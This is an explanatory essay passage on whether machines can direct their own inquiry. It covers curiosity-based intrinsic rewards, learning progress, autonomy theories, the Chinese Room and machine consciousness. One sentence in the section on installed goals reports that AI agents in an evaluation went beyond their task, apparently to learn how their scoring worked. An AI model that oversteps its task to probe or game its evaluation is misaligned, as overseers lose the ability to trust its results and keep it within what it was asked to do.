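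Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists agents that can build and train models under the future date "20XX?". For now, people and models share the work, so it is more accurate to say that the company is using its models to educate their successors than that the models are teaching themselves. If an agent ran the whole process, from finding its own weakness to keeping the correction, the result would still be self-taught even if we called it a successor. A baker who learns to let her dough rise also becomes a slightly different baker from the one who made dense loaves.

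## Whether the search is the machine's own

A sceptic can accept that machines find and fill gaps in their knowledge and still deny that the search is theirs. Ross King's team set Adam to work on yeast, and developers wrote the reward that trains a search agent to look things up. On this view, the machine finds the answer by itself but searches only because people set it to.

In 1950, Turing described a person who "injects" an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also used the image of an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but otherwise grows until it destroys the pile.

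The difference depends on how many new ideas each idea produces. If the average is 0.8, one injected idea leads to five ideas in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …). If the average is 1.1, the ideas never run out, and the fiftieth round of replies alone contains about 117. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size, that a small proportion were above it, and that animals were well below it. He asked whether a machine could be above it too, but he offered the comparison only as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

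A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one behaves like the piano string. Absolute Zero was closer to the large pile, because it went from one trivial program to a long series of exercises, although the training software kept prompting it for more. But Turing's comparison measures how productive a mind is, and a very productive machine could still spend all its time on somebody else's question. Turing also estimated that most people would fail the test.

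### Curiosity as a reward

Researchers can make a machine explore without giving it a question or a task by using an intrinsic reward, which the system calculates from its own learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from outside the learner, like the points in a video game.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment will react. His earlier design, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, rewarded the system whenever its prediction was wrong, so the system looked for situations it predicted badly. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank, and the system got "bored" and moved on.

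Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this reward:

reward = η/2 × sum of (predicted feature − actual feature)²

The features are numbers that summarise what the agent sees after it acts, and η sets the size of the reward. Suppose there are two features and η is 1. If the agent predicts 0.2 and 0.9 but the actual values are 0.2 and 0.4, the squared differences are 0 and 0.25, so the reward is 0.125, compared with 0 for a perfect prediction.

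The choice of features affects what the agent is curious about. An agent that had to predict every pixel in an image would stay curious forever about leaves moving in the wind, since it could never predict where each leaf would be. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the features on a different task, working out from two successive images what the agent had just done. Moving leaves don't help with that task, so the training doesn't push the features to represent them.

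One test used a three-dimensional maze with a reward only at the goal, at least 270 steps away. Without curiosity, the learning method never found the goal, but the same method with curiosity learned to reach it every time. It still learned to reach the goal when white noise covered 40% of the view, while an agent that predicted the pixels themselves struggled.

### Playing without a score

Pathak and colleagues also had an agent play *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because an agent that dies sees only a small part of the game, which it soon learns to predict. The agent got no further than a pit 38% of the way through, because jumping over it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. It never received any sign that the level continued beyond the pit, so the rest was an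 unknown unknown that curiosity about what it could already see did not help it discover.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran a larger study, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended. In 75% of the Atari games, the best version still collected more points than a player that moved at random. With far more computing power, an agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When curious agents controlled both sides of the table-tennis game *Pong*, their rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

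In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent keeps hitting them and earns points as a by-product. It also avoids losing, because that would bring back the full wall, which it has seen many times. The researchers gave the agent an incentive to learn, and it developed the goals of hitting bricks and avoiding losses on its own.

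A sceptic can fairly object that beating a random player is a low standard, and that in a few games, such as one based on ice hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues also suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers make exploring lead to progress. Some of the credit for the agents' success therefore belongs to those designers.

### The noisy television

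An agent rewarded for failing to predict things can keep earning that reward forever by watching something random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, though with enough training agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

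The features that ignored the moving leaves did not solve this problem, because the agent could control the television, unlike the wind. The image on the screen therefore contained information about the action the agent had just taken.

The same team explained the weakness in a second paper. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

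- The learner has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The learner lacks necessary information, or its model is too simple.
- The training has failed to find the best model available.

Only the first is a gap that more experience of the same kind will fill. A reward for prediction errors applies equally to all four, so it doesn't separate questions worth investigating from those that have no answer.

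Their solution was to change what the agent predicts. A second neural network with fixed random weights turns each picture into a set of numbers, and the agent has to predict those numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same picture always produces the same ones, so the prediction error mainly shows how unfamiliar the picture is. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are very far apart, agents using this method without the score consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. However, the method rewards novelty, so an agent is still rewarded for watching a television that keeps showing new pictures.

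### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber proposed a better answer in 1991, which was to reward the improvement in a prediction instead of the error. Suppose an agent can press a button that always lights a lamp, or it can toss a coin. At first it gives each outcome a probability of 50%. The error is the square of one minus the probability it gave to what happened:

| Attempt | Lamp: error | Lamp: progress | Coin: error | Coin: progress |
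|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the agent is rewarded for error, it soon gets more reward from the coin than from the lamp, and always will. If it is rewarded for progress, it gets nothing from the coin, and the lamp rewards it only until it has learned how the lamp works. The agent then has a reason to look for something else to learn. Rewarding progress would also remove a weakness of Absolute Zero, which could keep earning rewards for exercises that the model solved only by luck.

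Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions followed rules and others were random. The curious system soon concentrated on the states where it could expect to improve, and its errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than those of a system that explored at random.

Measuring progress in complicated environments proved difficult, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use two networks. One predicts what the agent will see next, and the other estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

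reward = expected error before the update − actual error after it

where each error is on a logarithmic scale. They compared the method with six others in a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. These are some of the results, given as the share of possible positions and speeds that the agent visited:

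| What the agent was rewarded for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors, using features related to its own actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Unfamiliar states, using a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The first method, which ignored the leaves, explored very well until the agent could produce the noise itself. Learning progress gave the best result with noise, though several other methods did better when there was no noise. The averages come from only five runs. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration in noisy environments as an open problem.

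Researchers also disagree about how to define progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that a common formula may not be the best one, and that the size of a change in error should count whether the error rises or falls. If someone rewired the lamp, for example, the agent's error would suddenly rise. A formula that rewards only improvement would steer the agent away from the lamp just when there was something new to learn.

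### The argument from installed goals

An agent that follows learning progress can tell where its knowledge is improving and choose what to practise accordingly. But it did not choose to be curious. The sceptic's argument has three lines:

1. An inquiry is one's own only if nobody else installed the drive behind it.
2. People installed the drives of machines.
3. So a machine's inquiries are not its own.

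The second line is true of the reward formulas, which researchers wrote, but less clearly true of the aims a machine acquires while pursuing the reward. Nobody wrote "avoid enemies" into the program that played *Super Mario Bros.* Samuel would have called avoiding them a subsidiary intention, derived from the one the programmers supplied.

Turing imagined such a derivation in a machine that reasons logically. A teacher tells the machine to do its homework. It already accepts that everything the teacher says is true, and its builders designed it to carry out any order it accepts as well established, so it starts its homework. He added that the machine might produce some orders of this kind itself by generalising from experience. For example, it might learn not to use a method when another has proved faster. Such a rule would be new, but it would still serve the purpose the builders chose.

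In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents in a test had gone beyond their task, apparently to learn how the scoring worked, so machines sometimes seek information nobody asked them to find. But such a search may still serve a goal they acquired in training, so it doesn't refute the second line.

### Who installed human curiosity

The first line has a more serious problem, because nobody chooses to be curious. Evolution gave people brains that treat information as a reward, and upbringing influences what they become curious about. According to *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026), expecting to learn something activates the same dopamine circuits as basic rewards. If an installed drive makes an inquiry somebody else's, then people's inquiries aren't their own either.

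Human curiosity resembles the formulas. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes a classic theory that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Later theories add that people must expect to be able to learn. One of these, which grew out of work on robots and AI, holds that curiosity follows learning progress.

Psychologists have since found evidence for it in people. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) report in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* that people free to choose among learning activities track how fast they are improving. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments with noisy but learnable patterns. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress.

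Young children do something similar. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 four-year-olds play a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters whenever they liked. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress, and those who were more interested in progress also tended to learn better. This shows that following learning progress is compatible with choosing for oneself what to explore, though it doesn't show that a child and a curious program have the same experiences.

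The sceptic can reply that evolution had no plan for anyone, whereas an engineer decides what a machine should want. Turing's comparison of the two makes this difference look smaller. He matched the structure of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to work faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would correct it.

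Curiosity seems no less the learner's own when someone else planned it. Suppose two parents could select an embryo for genes that make children unusually inquisitive. Their daughter grows up to study beetles because she can't leave a question about them alone. Her parents selected for that drive, but she is still the one who wants to know about beetles. Someone could object to the parents' choice and still accept that the research is hers.

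### Directing one's own mind

Some sceptics answer that people direct their own minds. Even if a mind is an algorithm, they say, its owner largely creates it, whereas a model only carries out other people's instructions. This is partly true. A man who notices that he spends every evening reading about football can decide to learn Italian instead, and after a year he may find Italian more interesting. Schmidhuber's system could move to another part of its world when it stopped making progress in one, but it could not replace learning progress with a different goal.

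But revising aims can't explain where a person's first aims came from. When the man decided to learn Italian, he acted on things he already cared about, such as talking to his wife's parents. If he chose to care about those too, he had reasons for that choice, and those reasons soon lead back to a childhood in which he chose very little. The aims people start with, and may later revise, are ones they did not choose. A sceptic who makes revision the test therefore has to accept that an installed drive can become one's own, which makes the first line of the argument false.

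Philosophers of autonomy disagree about what else makes a desire a person's own. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that it depends on the person's attitude to the desires that move them. An addict who hates his craving acts against his own will when he gives in to it, while someone who is glad to love music acts on a desire of her own, wherever it came from. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it, including all nonhuman animals and very young children.

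By this standard the curious game-players are wantons, since they have no attitude to their own curiosity. So are the apes that looked into the tubes and probably the four-year-olds with the touchscreen. The sceptic can say that their inquiries are not fully their own, but a four-year-old can still notice that she doesn't know where a character is hiding. A language model can generate statements approving of its aims, but these are weak evidence of endorsement, because training affects the statements as well as the model's behaviour.

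Other philosophers think that a desire's history matters too. Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman a passion for beetles overnight, together with a sincere wish to keep it. She endorses the desire, so it is her own by Frankfurt's test, but many people would say that the hypnotist had taken control of her. Alfred Mele has argued that values may not be a person's own if someone instilled them by bypassing her ability to control her own mind.

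This gives the sceptic a better argument than the fact that somebody installed the drive, but it doesn't fit a new machine well. The hypnotist overrode a person who already had other interests. When researchers write a reward for a network with random weights, they have no earlier values to override, just as there are none in a newborn baby. The account would fit better if developers retrained a system that had already formed stable aims.

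None of these accounts rules out a machine conducting its own inquiry. A machine might one day examine and revise its aims. The agents that play *Super Mario Bros.* don't do this, and people still set the priorities when AI systems do research. The sceptic is right that today's machines mostly pursue aims that people gave them, but this doesn't reduce what they can find out. A chemist may have no interest in glue, but if her employer tells her to develop a stronger one and she succeeds, her discovery is as real as if she had chosen the project herself.

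### The Chinese Room

Another objection starts from the claim that machines understand nothing. If that is true, a machine may seem to know nothing, and then it can't know that it lacks knowledge. The best-known argument for the claim is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but he receives pages of Chinese writing and has a rule book in English that tells him which symbols to match with which. The rules refer only to the shapes of the symbols. People outside send in questions in Chinese and get back good answers, also in Chinese, yet Searle understands none of them. A computer is in the same position, he argues, because it too only handles symbols according to their shapes. The teaching page *The Chinese Room* sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

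1. To be intelligent, a machine must understand what it is doing.
2. Nothing that operates only by purely formal rules can understand what it is doing.
3. Machines necessarily operate only by purely formal rules.
4. So machines can't understand what they are doing and can't be intelligent.

Learning from data does not avoid this argument. A network that learns still multiplies and adds numbers, and Searle could do that arithmetic in his room. His third step needs only the undisputed sense of following a program, in which code and input cause every operation. The argument therefore depends mainly on its second step.

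The most common answer to Searle is that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, because he is only one part of it, as a nerve cell is only one part of a brain. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics answer that this assumes what he needs to prove. If carrying out the rules produces understanding, a man who has memorised them might contain an understanding of Chinese that he can't access when he thinks in English.

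Another answer is that the room lacks contact with the world. A child learns the word "apple" by seeing, holding and eating apples, so a computer in a robot with cameras and hands might attach its symbols to things. Searle replied that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. This is a good reply to the view that contact with the world is enough for understanding, but a weaker one to the view that understanding requires both contact and the right kind of processing, because the original room has only the processing.

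Turing had already answered a similar objection thirty years earlier. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine could not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and "know that it had written it". Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, examiners find out whether students understand a subject by questioning them. Turing imagined asking a sonnet writer why the poem compares someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day, and being told that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

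Sceptics about machines need a reason for applying a stricter standard to them than to people. Even so, a machine that gives good answers may not understand them. People have the same kind of brain and a shared evolutionary history, which gives each person some reason to think that others have minds too. That reason doesn't extend to computers.

### Two senses of knowing

In the functional sense of "know", a system knows something if it holds the information and can use it to give right answers or act successfully. A stronger sense also requires understanding or conscious experience, and this is the sense Searle's argument concerns.

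Suppose Searle's rule book contains nothing about the price of tea in a certain village. When asked about it, he follows a rule for such cases and sends out Chinese symbols that mean "I don't know. Please send me this week's price list." Someone outside sends in the list, and the next answer is right. Searle doesn't know that he asked for anything, but in the functional sense the room detected a gap, asked for the missing information and used it.

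The experiments with language models concern this functional sense. When researchers lowered a model's internal confidence, it abstained more often, whether or not it understood the questions. Adam found out which yeast genes encode certain enzymes, and that result doesn't depend on whether it knew what yeast was. A sceptic who says that machines can't "really" know that they don't know may be right in the stronger sense, but that is no reason to expect a machine to miss gaps or fail to fill them.

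Some sceptics draw practical conclusions from the lack of understanding. Bishop (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* that AI systems make mistakes because computation "cannot understand anything at all". He links understanding to the ability to apply knowledge from one domain in another, and he saw almost no progress on this. Tests can measure such transfer. Absolute Zero, for example, trained only on programming exercises but also got better at mathematics. This is modest transfer between related subjects, and it doesn't prove that the model understood either. But if a lack of understanding is supposed to prevent transfer, the result counts against that part of Bishop's case. Otherwise, his claim has no implications for what machines can learn.

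### Consciousness and moral status

People sometimes take a machine's ability to recognise its own ignorance as a sign that it is conscious, and a few theories of consciousness give this view some support. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state, so a machine that monitors its own states meets at least part of what these theories require. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed properties that would count as evidence of consciousness in AI according to various scientific theories, including the ability to monitor one's own perceptions and tell reliable ones from noise.

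The properties on their list are indicators of consciousness, and having one is far from proof. A postcode reader that sends doubtful envelopes to a human sorter monitors its own uncertainty, but hardly anyone would call it conscious. Other theories are based on different features, such as a central store that makes information available to many parts of the system at once, or signals that return from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Searle thought that consciousness depends on the brain's biological processes, so in his view no amount of self-monitoring by a program would be enough.

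Failing to recognise its own ignorance doesn't show that a system lacks consciousness. A man with a high fever may be confused about what he knows and still feel dreadful. Most people are sure that newborn babies feel pain, though babies can't report gaps in their knowledge.

Many philosophers think the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status, which means that a being's interests matter for its own sake. On that view, tormenting a mouse would be wrong even if the mouse had never noticed its own ignorance, and a machine that detected all the gaps in its knowledge but felt nothing would have no suffering to prevent. Others think having aims and acting on reasons might matter even without feelings. For them, the ability to investigate something of one's own accord could be relevant, but they would still have to decide what kind of agency is enough.

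The vocabulary of this research can be misleading. A curious agent's "reward" is a number that the training software uses to adjust weights, and its "boredom" is the effect of that number falling towards zero. Turing noted that his definitions of reward and punishment did not presuppose feelings in the machine. Since they did not exclude feelings either, learning from rewards does not show whether anything feels good or bad to a machine.
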